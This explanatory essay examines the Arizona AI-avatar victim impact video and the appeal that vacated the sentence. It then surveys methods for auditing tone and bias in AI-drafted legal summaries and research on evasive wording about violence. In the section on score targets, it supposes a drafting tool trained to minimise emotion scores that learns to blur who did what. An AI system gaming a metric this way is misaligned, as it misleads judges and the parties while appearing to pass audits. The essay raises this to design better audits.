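In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, at a red light in Chandler, Arizona. A first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but those verdicts were thrown out because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). A second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter, according to Brown's *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (2026).

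Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, hid her feelings through both trials to avoid influencing the jurors. "You're told that you cannot react, you cannot emote, you cannot cry," she told Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*. She looked forward to the sentencing hearing because her family could finally react there. She collected 48 statements from people who had known her brother, but struggled to write her own. She had not forgiven Horcasitas, but she was sure her brother would have.

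So she wrote a second script, this time as if Pelkey were speaking. Her husband and a business partner had only a few days to turn it into a video. They used several AI tools, a recording of Pelkey about four and a half minutes long, and the photograph from his funeral, which they edited to remove a pair of sunglasses and trim his beard. AI supplied the face and the voice, but Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she wrote the words herself.

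Ten people spoke for Pelkey at the hearing on 1 May 2025, and the family played the video last. The avatar began by saying it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. It told Horcasitas that in another life they "probably could have been friends", and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." It also called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, in contrast to how the courtroom had portrayed him. The video also included some real footage of him.

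Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, did not object to the video. He told Good Morning America that he had no advance notice of it and that it showed a "kinder, more gentle" Pelkey than the man he accused of starting the confrontation. Arizona law does not require victims to disclose their statements beforehand or face cross-examination on them, so a defence lawyer may have only seconds to decide whether to interrupt a grieving family.

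### Forgiveness, then the maximum

The judge, Todd Lang, told the court, "I loved that AI." He said he felt it was genuine and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character he had heard about that day. He told the family that although they were angry and had demanded the maximum sentence, they had let Pelkey "speak from his heart, as you saw it". He added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence."

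The phrase "as you saw it" is some evidence that Lang knew he was hearing Wales's opinion. His last remark is harder to defend, because he treated an omission from the script as a fact about the dead man, although the avatar could say only what Wales had written.

Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Because the state had alleged no aggravating factors, 10.5 years was the most Lang could give. He remarked that it was more than the state wanted.

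The message of forgiveness may have made things worse for Horcasitas, perhaps by making Pelkey's death seem a greater loss. But Lang had also listened to ten people speak for Pelkey and to a family that wanted the maximum, and either could explain the sentence without the video.

Horcasitas had also pleaded guilty to endangerment, for which he got more than two years. The state wanted him to serve that term and the manslaughter term one after the other, but Lang let him serve them at the same time. In Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, Lamm said his client would therefore serve less time than the state had requested. The video might have made Lang harsher about the manslaughter, more lenient about the total, both or neither. It cannot have shortened the manslaughter term, because Lang imposed the maximum.

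### From *Booth* to *Payne*

American law has gone back and forth on how much of a family's grief a sentencing court should hear. In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), jurors in a death penalty case had heard a statement describing the characters of an elderly couple murdered in their Baltimore home, the family's suffering, and the family's opinions of the crime and the killer. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that using such statements in capital sentencing violated the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

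The majority reasoned that a killer often knows nothing about the victim's family, so the family's grief is a poor measure of his blame. It also worried that a death sentence might depend on how articulate the relatives were, or on whether the victim had any surviving relatives. Justice Byron White replied in dissent that prosecutors and witnesses also differ in eloquence, and that courts do not reduce everyone to the level of the least able speaker.

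The Court reversed itself four years later in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). A jury had convicted Pervis Payne of murdering a young mother and her two-year-old daughter and of trying to kill her three-year-old son. The boy's grandmother testified that he cried for his mother. The Court held, six to three, that states may let a capital jury hear this kind of evidence because the jury may legitimately consider the harm a crime causes.

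*Payne* left in place the part of *Booth* that bars relatives from giving a capital jury their opinions of the crime, the defendant and the right sentence. That rule did not stop Pelkey's family from demanding the maximum, because Horcasitas never faced the death penalty. *Payne* also left in place the general guarantee of due process, under which a court can give relief if evidence is so unduly prejudicial that it makes the proceeding fundamentally unfair.

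Within those limits, the law gives victims and their families wide latitude. The law professor Paul Cassell writes in *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing*, a May 2025 repost on Libertarian Guide, that all fifty states and the federal system allow victims to make statements, and that after a homicide the family does so as the victim's representative. The family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, told News-Press NOW that Arizona allows statements in any digital format. A critic in Mind Matters (2025) objects that the rules of evidence barely restrict what these statements contain and that they only increase penalties. The experiments on mock jurors show a more complicated pattern, and Lang's sentence does not settle the question either.

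### How the panel reached its decision

Horcasitas filed his appeal on the day of the sentencing. The docket in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) shows that the case then paused for more than two months in 2025 while the trial court and the parties settled what the record contained. Pelkey's family and the state filed separate briefs. Judge D. Steven Williams wrote for a unanimous three-judge panel, which affirmed the conviction but vacated the sentence.

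Lamm did not object to the video at the hearing, which made the appeal harder to win. When a defendant has not objected, Arizona's appeal courts review only for fundamental error. The defendant must then show that an error occurred, that it was fundamental and that it caused prejudice. The Arizona Court of Appeals (2025) applied this burden in an unrelated assault case. An objection would also have forced Lang to explain why he was admitting the video and how he meant to use it, but without one the panel had only his spontaneous remarks.

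The state argued that there was no error because the video was reliable. It said that the video reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, that the two had been close, and that the message was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read at the hearing. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from any other video that families show, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

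The panel compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court decision. Those photographs showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave, and the court had treated them as close to the limit of what is acceptable. "The AI video crossed that line," the panel wrote. The photographs recorded a moment the children had lived through, while the video "does not reflect actual events" and came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister".

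The panel said the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and Pelkey's own voice. When a sister tells a judge "my brother would have forgiven you", the judge can ask how well she knew him and what she might want from the hearing. A likeness of the brother saying "I believe in forgiveness" hides the sister's role, which makes those questions easier to overlook.

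This is a slightly odd use of "reliability". Wales's belief about her brother is equally good evidence of his views whether she or an avatar states it. The delivery changes only how easily the judge can see that the belief is hers. The panel's real complaint seems to be about attribution, which is a sounder ground than a general claim that AI images are untrustworthy.

It also explains why the panel thought no disclaimer could cure the error. The avatar's opening words made clear that the judge was not watching a real recording, but not that the opinions he was hearing weren't Pelkey's, and the claim to be "a true representation" encouraged that mistake. Lang had heard the disclaimer and still spoke of what "he" had asked for. A better disclaimer might have worked. A caption reading "Stacey Wales wrote these words" throughout the video would at least have named the right speaker, but the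 panel's broad wording seems to rule that out too.

The real footage was acceptable, unlike the avatar, because it showed Pelkey as he had been and nobody had invented what he said in it.

The finding of prejudice is the weakest step in the panel's reasoning. The panel conceded that the record did not show exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but wrote that "there is no question it played a role". Lang's praise supports that, but he might have imposed the same term without the video, given everything else he had heard. The panel nonetheless concluded that his reliance on the video had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair, which is the test set in *Payne*.

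### Emotional weight was the defence's argument

The phrase "undue emotional weight" comes from Horcasitas's appeal. Gault attributes it to the court in the headline and opening sentence, while Bot Mutiny and Brown present it as the defence's argument.

In a later case, a test based on emotional weight could exclude a real home video that left the whole courtroom in tears, yet might admit a dull AI avatar. The panel's reasoning leads to the opposite result in both cases. A software check for emotional language would not have helped here, since the script is gentle and most of its emotional words are positive. Nor could anyone have tested the script for tone fidelity, because Pelkey had left no such speech to compare it with.

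The two grounds overlap, though. The defence also argued that a lifelike figure gave invented words "authority and authenticity", which is close to what the panel held. The panel also took its line from *Rose*, where the photographs were genuine and the concern was their emotional force. The video was improper because its statement was invented, but that error would have had little consequence if the video had not moved Lang. Its effect on the judge made the error serious enough to undo the sentence.

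That effect surprised some experts. Maura Grossman, who studies AI in legal cases at the University of Waterloo, told Kim in 2025 that the video's impact was "more limited" because a judge, not a jury, was watching. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thought a sincere attempt to represent a dead victim was probably the least objectionable use of AI to create false videos. Grossman's point is a version of the old assumption that judges can recognise improper material and set it aside, but Lang had no reason to disregard the video because he did not see it as improper.

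### The family's reply

Wales told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge and saw nothing wrong with that. She argued that nobody leaves a cinema complaining that a film was too powerful, and that it is hard to convey a life of 37 years in a two-hour hearing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes her saying that the family's one goal was "to humanize Chris and to make a judge feel". This describes the purpose of victim impact statements more candidly than most accounts do, and *Payne* gives it some support.

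She also pointed out that no jury saw the video, that the family made it only after the guilty verdict, and that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned it once. But Bot Mutiny notes that the excerpt of his remarks in the opinion refers to it several times. Wales compared the ruling to the early suspicion of photography, which she said took about 15 years and five landmark cases to overcome. The comparison does not fully answer the panel's objection, because a photograph of a grave shows something that happened. It is more useful as a prediction that courts will learn to see avatars as the work of whoever scripted them.

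The family says it respects the decision. Wales plans to use the script again at the resentencing, but to read it aloud in person. She told Gault that only the delivery of her brother's message would change. The panel did not rule on that plan, but it fits the panel's reasoning, because everyone in the room will see who is speaking.

Lang is due to impose the new sentence, according to Gault. No date had been set in early October, and neither a new sentence nor a further appeal appears to have been reported since. The second hearing will have the same script and judge but a different speaker. That makes it close to a matched-pair test, but a poor one, because Lang has already watched the video and cannot forget it. A second sentence of 10.5 years would therefore not show that the video had made no difference.

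### Statements that AI has polished

The ruling does not cover written statements that a chatbot has improved, which are likely to be far more common than avatars. In the Arizona case, AI generated a speaker to deliver words that a person had chosen. When someone uses a chatbot to polish a statement, the speaker is real and AI supplies some of the words.

The panel's objection to invention can still apply. Suppose a mother writes, "Most nights I don't sleep well," and a chatbot turns this into "I have not slept since the day he died." She reads it to the court, and the judge takes it as evidence of her harm. The statement attributes no words to the dead man, but the judge is again hearing a claim that did not originate with the apparent speaker. Models' revisions of student essays contained more emotional words than the drafts, so this kind of change is quite likely even if she asks only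 for help with the writing.

Unlike Pelkey, the mother can read the words and reject them. The problem largely goes away if she adopts the sentence because it is true, but if she keeps it because it sounds better than her own, the court has learned less about her than it thinks. The table shows how the panel's reasoning might extend to different kinds of help. Only the last row reflects an actual ruling.

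| Statement | Apparent speaker | Likely result under the panel's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A relative's own statement, with AI corrections to spelling and grammar | The relative | Acceptable |
| An AI draft from the relative's notes, which the relative checks and adopts | The relative | Acceptable if every claim is true |
| An AI draft that adds feelings or events the relative never described | The relative | Unreliable |
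| A surviving victim's own words in an AI copy of the victim's voice | The victim | Probably acceptable |
| A relative reading out what the dead victim would have said | The relative | Probably acceptable |
| An AI avatar of the dead victim reading a relative's script | The victim | Not acceptable |

The fourth row could matter to a victim whose injuries have left them unable to speak. An AI voice would then bring the court closer to the victim's own opinions, whereas the Pelkey video substituted his sister's opinions for his.

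A complete ban on AI help would be hard to justify. The *Booth* majority feared that sentences would depend on how well a family could express itself, and the Court accepted that risk in *Payne*. A chatbot could reduce that risk for relatives who have little schooling or are writing in a second language. The English judges criticised a police officer for asking Copilot for a "tear-jerking" statement, but that case was different because the officer was trying to increase the emotion, not to help the mother say what she meant.

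A court could allow AI help but ask relatives to keep their original notes, as California now requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report. A judge could then check whether "I have not slept" began as "I don't sleep well". Asking for the notes would treat a bereaved person a little like a suspect, so most judges would probably want to do it only when something in a statement seemed wrong. But while everyone in Lang's courtroom could see that the avatar was artificial, a judge reading a polished letter will usually not know that AI was involved.

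## How to audit tone: the gender-swap test of care-record summaries

A judge who reads one AI draft cannot tell whether the software would have described someone else in the same way. In a gender-swap test, a type of matched-pair test, the software summarises the same document twice, once with the person described as a man and once as a woman, so that the two summaries can be compared. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran the test on real social care records of 617 older people in one London local authority.

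### 617 people, each described as a man and as a woman

The records were "pen portraits", in which social workers describe the needs of a person they are assessing. Rickman used portraits of 200 to 500 words and left out any that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Meta's Llama 3 corrected the spelling and then changed the gender. Rickman discarded any pair whose two versions differed in number of sentences or words per sentence, not counting words like "man" and "woman".

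Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings. Two were from 2024 (Llama 3 and Google's Gemma) and two from 2019 (Meta's BART and Google's T5). They produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, topics or individual words. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most:

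| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| Describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |

"Text" and "describe" are so common for women because Gemma often began their summaries by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs"), whereas it began men's by describing the man. In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". For the woman's version of the same record, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, it named delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man but wrote "subsequent health complications" for the woman.

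Gemma mostly left things out of the women's summaries rather than inventing problems for the men. Rickman checked every summary for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented mentions in about 1.6 million checks. The overall differences in topic were modest, with Gemma using about 5% more physical health words and 8% more mental health words for men.

These models are now well out of date, so the results are a poor guide to what a court could buy today. Llama 3 may also have had a small advantage, because it prepared the texts it later summarised. But the method is still useful, and Rickman has published the code.

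### Why the wording matters for entitlement

In England, the right to care depends partly on the word "unable". Under *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015*, an adult's needs qualify if an impairment or illness leaves them unable to achieve at least two of ten outcomes, such as keeping clean or using their home safely, and this significantly affects their well-being. People who can manage alone, but only with "significant pain, distress or anxiety", also count as unable. A summary that calls a woman "able to maintain her personal care" therefore bears directly on the legal test. A rule requiring a flat tone could remove part of her claim by deleting "distressed".

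Gemma's summaries of women also scored as more positive than its summaries of men. This was probably a bias against women, because a summary could score as more positive partly because it mentioned fewer problems. A sentiment score can show that two texts differ, but someone who knows the law has to work out which person the difference benefits.

Rickman did not test whether social workers decide differently after reading the two versions, and accepts that meeting the person should correct some of the first impression. According to LSE, more than half of English councils use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which models. The study is therefore evidence that biased summaries could reduce the care women are entitled to, but it does not show that any woman lost care.

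Swapping the gender also gives clearer results than counting gendered words. *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries* (2023) counted male and female words in British and Indian judgments and in expert and model summaries of them. Such a count can show that a summary drops more of the female words, but not whether the model would have dropped the same passage if it had been about a man.

### Emotion lexicons

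To use any of these tests, a court needs a way to measure tone, and the simplest is an emotion lexicon. *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment* (Mohammad, 2020) explains the limits of such lexicons, including Mohammad's own widely used NRC Emotion Lexicon. They record what people associate with a word, which may not be what it means. People associate "party" with joy, for example, but in a court file a party is usually someone who is suing or being sued. A lexicon may also count "assault" and "victim" as emotional, although "assault" may simply be the charge.

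Mohammad recommends removing lexicon entries that don't suit a specialised field. That helps, but a court that removed "assault" would also miss "an assault on her dignity". Mohammad also advises comparing texts instead of relying on one text's score, and warns against drawing conclusions about a single sentence from its words. A lexicon score for one short summary is therefore close to useless by itself.

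Lexicons also miss emotion that comes from events. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) presents 192 short stories that convey strong emotion without naming it, each with a neutral twin. In one, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In its twin, the fund has grown by 4%. The NRC lexicon found a smaller share of emotion words in the emotional stories (6.0%) than in the neutral ones (7.1%). VADER, another word-based tool, scored six of the eight emotions in the wrong direction, and rated grief as slightly positive. Both tools could miss the emotion in a police report that mentions a dead child's shoes by the door.

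### Trained sentiment classifiers

A sentiment classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, so it can take some context into account. But it also learns patterns particular to those texts. Gamage, Warushavithana and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approach to Build an Automatic Sentiment Annotator for Legal Domain*, found that a classifier trained on film reviews rated "Sam is charged with a crime" as positive. Adjusting it for legal vocabulary raised its accuracy by about six percentage points, to just over 76%.

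Newer classifiers are better but still unreliable. The one Keeman tested distinguished the emotional stories from the neutral ones, but it identified the right emotion only 5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for texts that contained emotion words. An auditor would learn little from it about whether a draft made a defendant seem frightening or pitiable.

Rickman tested three classifiers on the original records before using any of them on the summaries. One gave different scores to the male and female versions of the same text, so Rickman dropped it. Any court that buys a classifier should do the same check first. The other two passed, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. As summaries got longer, one classifier rated them more positive and the other more negative. But both rated Gemma's summaries as more positive about women, and the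 word counts support that result, which makes it more convincing than either score alone.

A single score also does not show which party a sentence is positive or negative about. *Rule-Based Approach for Party-Based Sentiment Analysis in Legal Opinion Texts* (2020) gives the example of a sentence in which federal officials receive a tip that a man named Lee has sold drugs. It treats the sentence as positive for the government and negative for Lee. *SigmaLaw-ABSA* (2020) is a collection of sentences from court opinions in which people have labelled the sentiment towards each party. Checking for even treatment requires a score for each party, but Lee's negative score comes from the allegation, which a fair summary has to report.

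### Vector methods and Supreme Court dissents

Vector methods compare texts as lists of numbers, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with the student essays. In *Reason and Rhetoric*, an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, Collins (2025) applied a vector method to US Supreme Court opinions. Collins combined the lists for emotional words into one reference point and those for reasoning words into another, then measured which point each opinion was closer to. An opinion can therefore score as emotional even if it contains none of the chosen words.

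Collins also calculated a simpler ratio of emotional to reasoning words. On that measure, dissents became more emotional from the late 1960s but fell back to their earlier level around 1990. In the thesis abstract, Collins says only that emotion in dissents has risen significantly since the 1970s, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The results for majority opinions were even less stable, with the opinions becoming less emotional over time under an edited dictionary and more emotional under the original one.

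The main problem with both measures is that they partly capture what a case is about. The ratio counted "murder" as emotional, along with "support" and "credit". One of the highest-scoring opinions came from a murder case, and Collins attributes its score to the subject rather than the author's rhetoric. Collins thinks the vector method handles context better, but it also relies on a list of emotional words for its reference point. Neither method was checked against human readers.

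An audit can avoid much of this problem by comparing a summary with its source, or with its gender-swapped counterpart. Both texts are then about the same murder, so the subject should affect both scores about equally.

### Language models as raters

A language model can also rate tone directly and explain its rating. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' ratings of single words and images with people's. GPT-4o's ratings of emotions such as fear and sadness in words correlated with people's at about 0.9. The models did worse on arousal, or how stirring something is (0.59 to 0.81). That is a drawback for legal text, since "hit" and "battered" differ mainly in intensity. The models' ratings also varied less than people's, so asking a model 20 times is not the same as asking 20 readers.

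Models' ratings may match each other and still differ from people's. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three models and three senior law students rate the legal reasoning, not the tone, of GPT-5.4's analysis of 22 human rights cases. On thoroughness, the models agreed with one another far more than the students did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

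Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent but cannot replace human raters. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the students agreed so little that their average is a poor benchmark. By a standard calculation, even a perfect rater would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with it. People and models can both be more consistent when the task is clearer. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), where people and models rated the stance taken in 200 texts, the average correlation was 0.77 between pairs of people and 0.79 between pairs of models.

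Two other findings affect how a court should use a model as a rater. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports that models agreed more with human annotators when they read a court's opinion and the dissent together, as the annotators had. This suggests showing the model both summaries in a pair at once if human readers will see them that way. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that models summarising people's life stories underemphasised emotionally weighty events, and that larger models were not necessarily less biased. A rater with the same weakness as the drafter might miss this loss of emphasis.

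### Human readers and agreement

Human readers are the best check on tone, because the concern is how a text affects people. But they disagree, so an audit has to report how much. Raw agreement can mislead, since two readers who answer "fine" to nearly everything will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers judge the same 50 pairs of summaries as even or uneven. They agree on 40 pairs (80%), and each calls 15 pairs (30%) uneven. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%, of the pairs. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, which people usually describe as moderate.

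Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. In a study by Raina and colleagues, students agreed 97% of the time on whether each required step appeared in GPT-5.4's analysis, but a version of kappa for three raters was only 0.14. Nearly every answer was yes, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 96.5%. An audit of a good drafting tool would have the same problem, because most of the tool's summaries would be fine. One solution is to mix in some deliberately slanted summaries, which also tests whether the readers can spot a slant.

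### A worked audit of one summary

Suppose two neighbours, Anna Hart and Paul Voss, give a court written statements about an argument. Hart writes, "I was frightened, and I haven't used the garden since." Voss writes, "She shouted first. I was shaken, and I kicked the fence." They agree on the other facts. An AI tool produces this 100-word summary:

> Anna Hart has asked for a court order against her neighbour, Paul Voss. On 3 May they argued about a shared fence, and both shouted for about five minutes. Voss flew into a rage and kicked the fence, breaking a panel. Hart threw a flowerpot, which broke on his path. Nobody was hurt. Hart was terrified and has not used her garden since. Voss claims that Hart shouted first. He has paid for the panel, and Hart has apologised for throwing the pot. The court must decide whether to order Voss to stay away from Hart and her back garden.

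**Compare it with the source.** This tests tone fidelity, and the summary fails in three places:

| Source | Summary | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hart: "I was frightened" | "Hart was terrified" | Stronger, and now stated as fact |
| Voss: "I was shaken" | Nothing | Feeling lost |
| Voss: "I kicked the fence" | "Voss flew into a rage and kicked the fence" | Feeling added |

One feeling added and one lost might cancel out in a total score, so the auditor should report additions and losses separately. The auditor also needs the tool's first draft, which not every system keeps.

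**Counting emotional words** tests whether the tone is flat. A lexicon might flag "argued", "shouted" (twice), "rage", "hurt" and "terrified", which is 6 words in 100. Only "rage" and "terrified" describe what anyone felt, and "hurt" appears in a statement that nobody was hurt. The tool could get the count to zero only by leaving out the argument.

To test whether the tool treats both parties evenly, the auditor swaps their names and pronouns throughout both statements, so that Hart now kicks the fence and Voss throws the flowerpot. The tool then writes 20 summaries of each version, because its wording will vary from run to run.

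If the tool uses "flew into a rage" for the person who kicks the fence about equally often in both versions, the kick prompts the phrase. The tool may still be unfair in treating a kick as angrier than a thrown pot, but the person's gender is not the reason. If the phrase instead appears in 14 of 20 summaries when Voss kicks the fence and in 6 of 20 when Hart does, the tool probably treats the two people differently, because chance would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. The auditor would need to repeat the test with other names to confirm that gender is the cause, and with many other files before drawing conclusions about the tool in general.

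This swap would not reveal a bias against the defending party, because the person who kicks the fence is the defending party in both versions. To test for that bias, the auditor would have to change who asked for the order.

**Readers rate the pair.** The auditor shows readers one summary from each version side by side and asks which is harsher on the person who kicked the fence. This is another test of even treatment, based on how the summaries affect readers. The auditor first replaces the names with "Neighbour A" and "Neighbour B" and removes the pronouns, so that readers' own views about men and women don't affect the result. To test tone fidelity, the auditor can then give readers the statements and ask whether each summary adds or removes feeling. The two questions should be separate because a summary that exaggerates both parties' feelings equally treats them evenly but is still unfaithful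 to the statements.

### How many decisions an audit needs

If a tool recommends rulings, or a court wants to know whether a draft's tone changes them, the audit has to compare decisions as well as words. Small changes take a surprisingly large number of decisions to detect. For two separate groups, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

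p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that give a particular ruling. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a change from 50% to 53%, the formula gives about 4,350 per group, and a standard correction for counting whole decisions raises this to about 4,400.

| Change from 50% | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|
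| 10 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 3 points | 4,400 |
| 1 point | 39,400 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. A study of 22 cases has almost no chance of detecting a small difference. In Raina and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 predicted the court's ruling 82% of the time with one prompt and 77% with two others, a difference of one case.

Detecting a 3-point change would take about 8,800 decisions in total. That is practical with models, and Chun and Elkins collected nearly twice as many to measure decision drift. It is not practical with judges, since Wistrich and colleagues took about five years to test around 1,800 judges. Even if all those judges had ruled on the same case, the experiment could have reliably detected only changes of nearly 7 points or more.

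Models also have the advantage of being able to rule on both versions of a case without remembering the first. Only the pairs with different rulings then matter, so the audit needs fewer cases. If the rulings differed in 10% of pairs, about 870 pairs would be enough to detect a 3-point change. The pairs should come from many files, since thousands of runs on one file mostly show how the model handles that file.

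However, a test on models shows only how models respond. Even if a court established very precisely that a tool's own recommendations don't change with tone, it wouldn't know whether the tone of the tool's summaries influences the judges who read them. To find out, it would have to test judges, and that test could detect only large effects.

### What happens when the score becomes the target

Once a score decides which tool a court buys, vendors have a reason to improve the score in whatever way is easiest. Similarly, in finance, *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies whose filings had more machine readers cut back on language that algorithms rate as negative. The researchers used the arrival of two tools, a finance word list in 2011 and the language model BERT in 2018, to help show that machine readers were the cause.

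A drafting tool could learn to replace specific facts with vague wording without anyone intending it. Suppose a vendor has a model write ten versions of each summary and trains it to prefer the one with the fewest emotional words. "Voss punched Hart" might become "there was physical contact between the parties", and "the victim" might become "the individual". Each change improves the score, but the reader no longer knows who hit whom. Gemma's summaries of women show what this could look like. Google presumably didn't train Gemma for a low emotion score, but "health complications" would do better on most such scores than "delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19".

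A tool that is equally vague about everyone would pass the swap test. Checking each summary against a list of important facts would catch much of this vagueness, but a tool could still learn to include every listed fact and slant the others. A court could make that harder by keeping some of its test cases and measures secret from the vendor, changing them regularly, and having people read a random sample of real drafts.

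## When neutral wording misleads, and the case for emotion in judging

A drafting tool that turned "Voss punched Hart" into "there was physical contact between the parties" would be copying an old human habit of describing violence in calm language that hides who did what. Researchers have studied this habit in television news about police killings and in judgments on sexual assault, where it was common.

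### Killings in which nobody kills

Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Officer-Involved*, compared American television news about 5,759 fatal shootings by police and 7,943 by civilians between 2013 and 2019. They took "a police officer killed a man" as the clearest way to report a killing. They then used software to look for four less clear forms in about 467,000 sentences:

| Form | Example |
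|---|---|
| Passive voice | A man was killed by a police officer. |
| Action turned into a noun | A man was killed in an officer-involved shooting. |
| No actor | A man was killed. |
| Verb that needs no actor | A man died. |

At least one of these forms appeared in 36% of the sentences about police killings and 29% of those about civilian killings. The gap was 7 percentage points after the researchers allowed for differences such as the victim's age and the TV station, and 12 points in a story's opening sentence. The researchers included civilian killings only if the story named a suspect, because reporters often don't know who shot someone, and "a man was killed" may then be the only honest wording.

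The gap was about 13 points when the victim was not reported to have a weapon and about 6 when one was reported. Neither viewers' politics nor station ownership seemed to explain the evasive wording. However, in a comparison covering six police departments, news coverage tended to be more evasive when the department's own statement about the shooting was too. *Adding Insult to Injury* (2022) examines officials' first statements after deaths in 2016 in which the victim had posed no threat. Officials frequently obscured the use of force or claimed there had been a threat.

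Moreno-Medina and colleagues also tested whether the wording matters. In March 2022 they gave 2,402 people a short news story about a real police killing, with one of four opening sentences. In one version a 52-year-old man "was killed by a police officer", and in another he "died in an officer-involved shooting". Some stories added that he was reportedly armed.

When the opening did not say outright that an officer had killed the man, the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible fell by 9 percentage points, or 13%. Those figures imply a drop from about 69% to 60% (a Cohen's h of roughly 0.2). Adding that the man was armed lowered the share by the same amount, so the grammar mattered about as much as a fact most people would consider important.

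The passive voice alone made no significant difference. "A man was killed by a police officer" gives the same facts as the active version, whereas "died in an officer-involved shooting" omits who fired. This fits the evidence from mock jurors, where changes of fact had clearer effects than changes of wording. But the missing fact may not be the whole explanation. When people retold the story, those who had read "killed in an officer-involved shooting" were almost as likely as readers of the active version to say that an officer had shot or killed the man. Those who had read "died in an officer-involved shooting" were 16 points less likely to say so.

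Readers also tended to copy the grammar. When they described the event a few minutes later, 73% of those who had read the active version used the active voice, compared with about 38% of those who had read "died". An officer or judge who reads an evasive AI draft might repeat its wording in the same way.

There is much less evidence that evasive wording changes opinion outside experiments. The researchers report that a 10-point rise in evasive sentences in local news was associated with a 9.5% rise in support for police funding, but their coefficient implies a rise of only about 0.1%.

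Grammar may affect how readers assign responsibility even when a text names the attacker. *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) describes an experiment by Niemi and Young with fictional reports of rape. Readers were more likely to shift some responsibility to the victim when the victim was the grammatical subject of most sentences.

### Judgments in the language of affection

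Since 1983, Canadian law has treated sexual assault as a form of violence. *Fitting words to deeds* (Coates, Bavelas and Gibson, 1995) examines 12 trial judgments from British Columbia and Yukon, in which judges often used words better suited to consensual sex. In one case, the court had found a man guilty of raping a woman, yet the judge called each rape a "bout of intercourse". Another judge described the molesting of a girl as "fondling", which suggests affection.

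Other sentences left out the person who acted. A stranger had assaulted a ten-year-old girl in her own bed, and the judge wrote that "there was advantage taken of a situation which presented itself". An emotion lexicon would flag little in that sentence.

The study is stronger evidence that such language occurred than of how common it was, because the researchers quote striking phrases from a small sample. Two of the 12 cases were acquittals, in which a judge might have had reason to avoid calling the event an assault. The researchers also go too far when they suggest replacing "sustained some bruises and a temporary limp" with a statement that the accused hit the woman hard enough to cause these injuries. The conviction alone does not establish that, since she could have hurt herself in a fall. A language model instructed to always name an actor might make the same mistake.

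Later work used larger samples. Bavelas and Coates (2001), in *Is it sex or assault?*, examined 75 judgments from British Columbia. Coates and Wade (2004), in *Telling it like it isn't*, report that judges in this earlier research most often described the assaults as erotic, romantic or affectionate acts. Their own study covered 64 judgments in which the court had convicted the man. They found 208 psychological explanations of the assaults, most commonly alcohol or drugs (35%) and sexual drive (31%). They classed 97% of these as hiding violence or reducing the man's responsibility.

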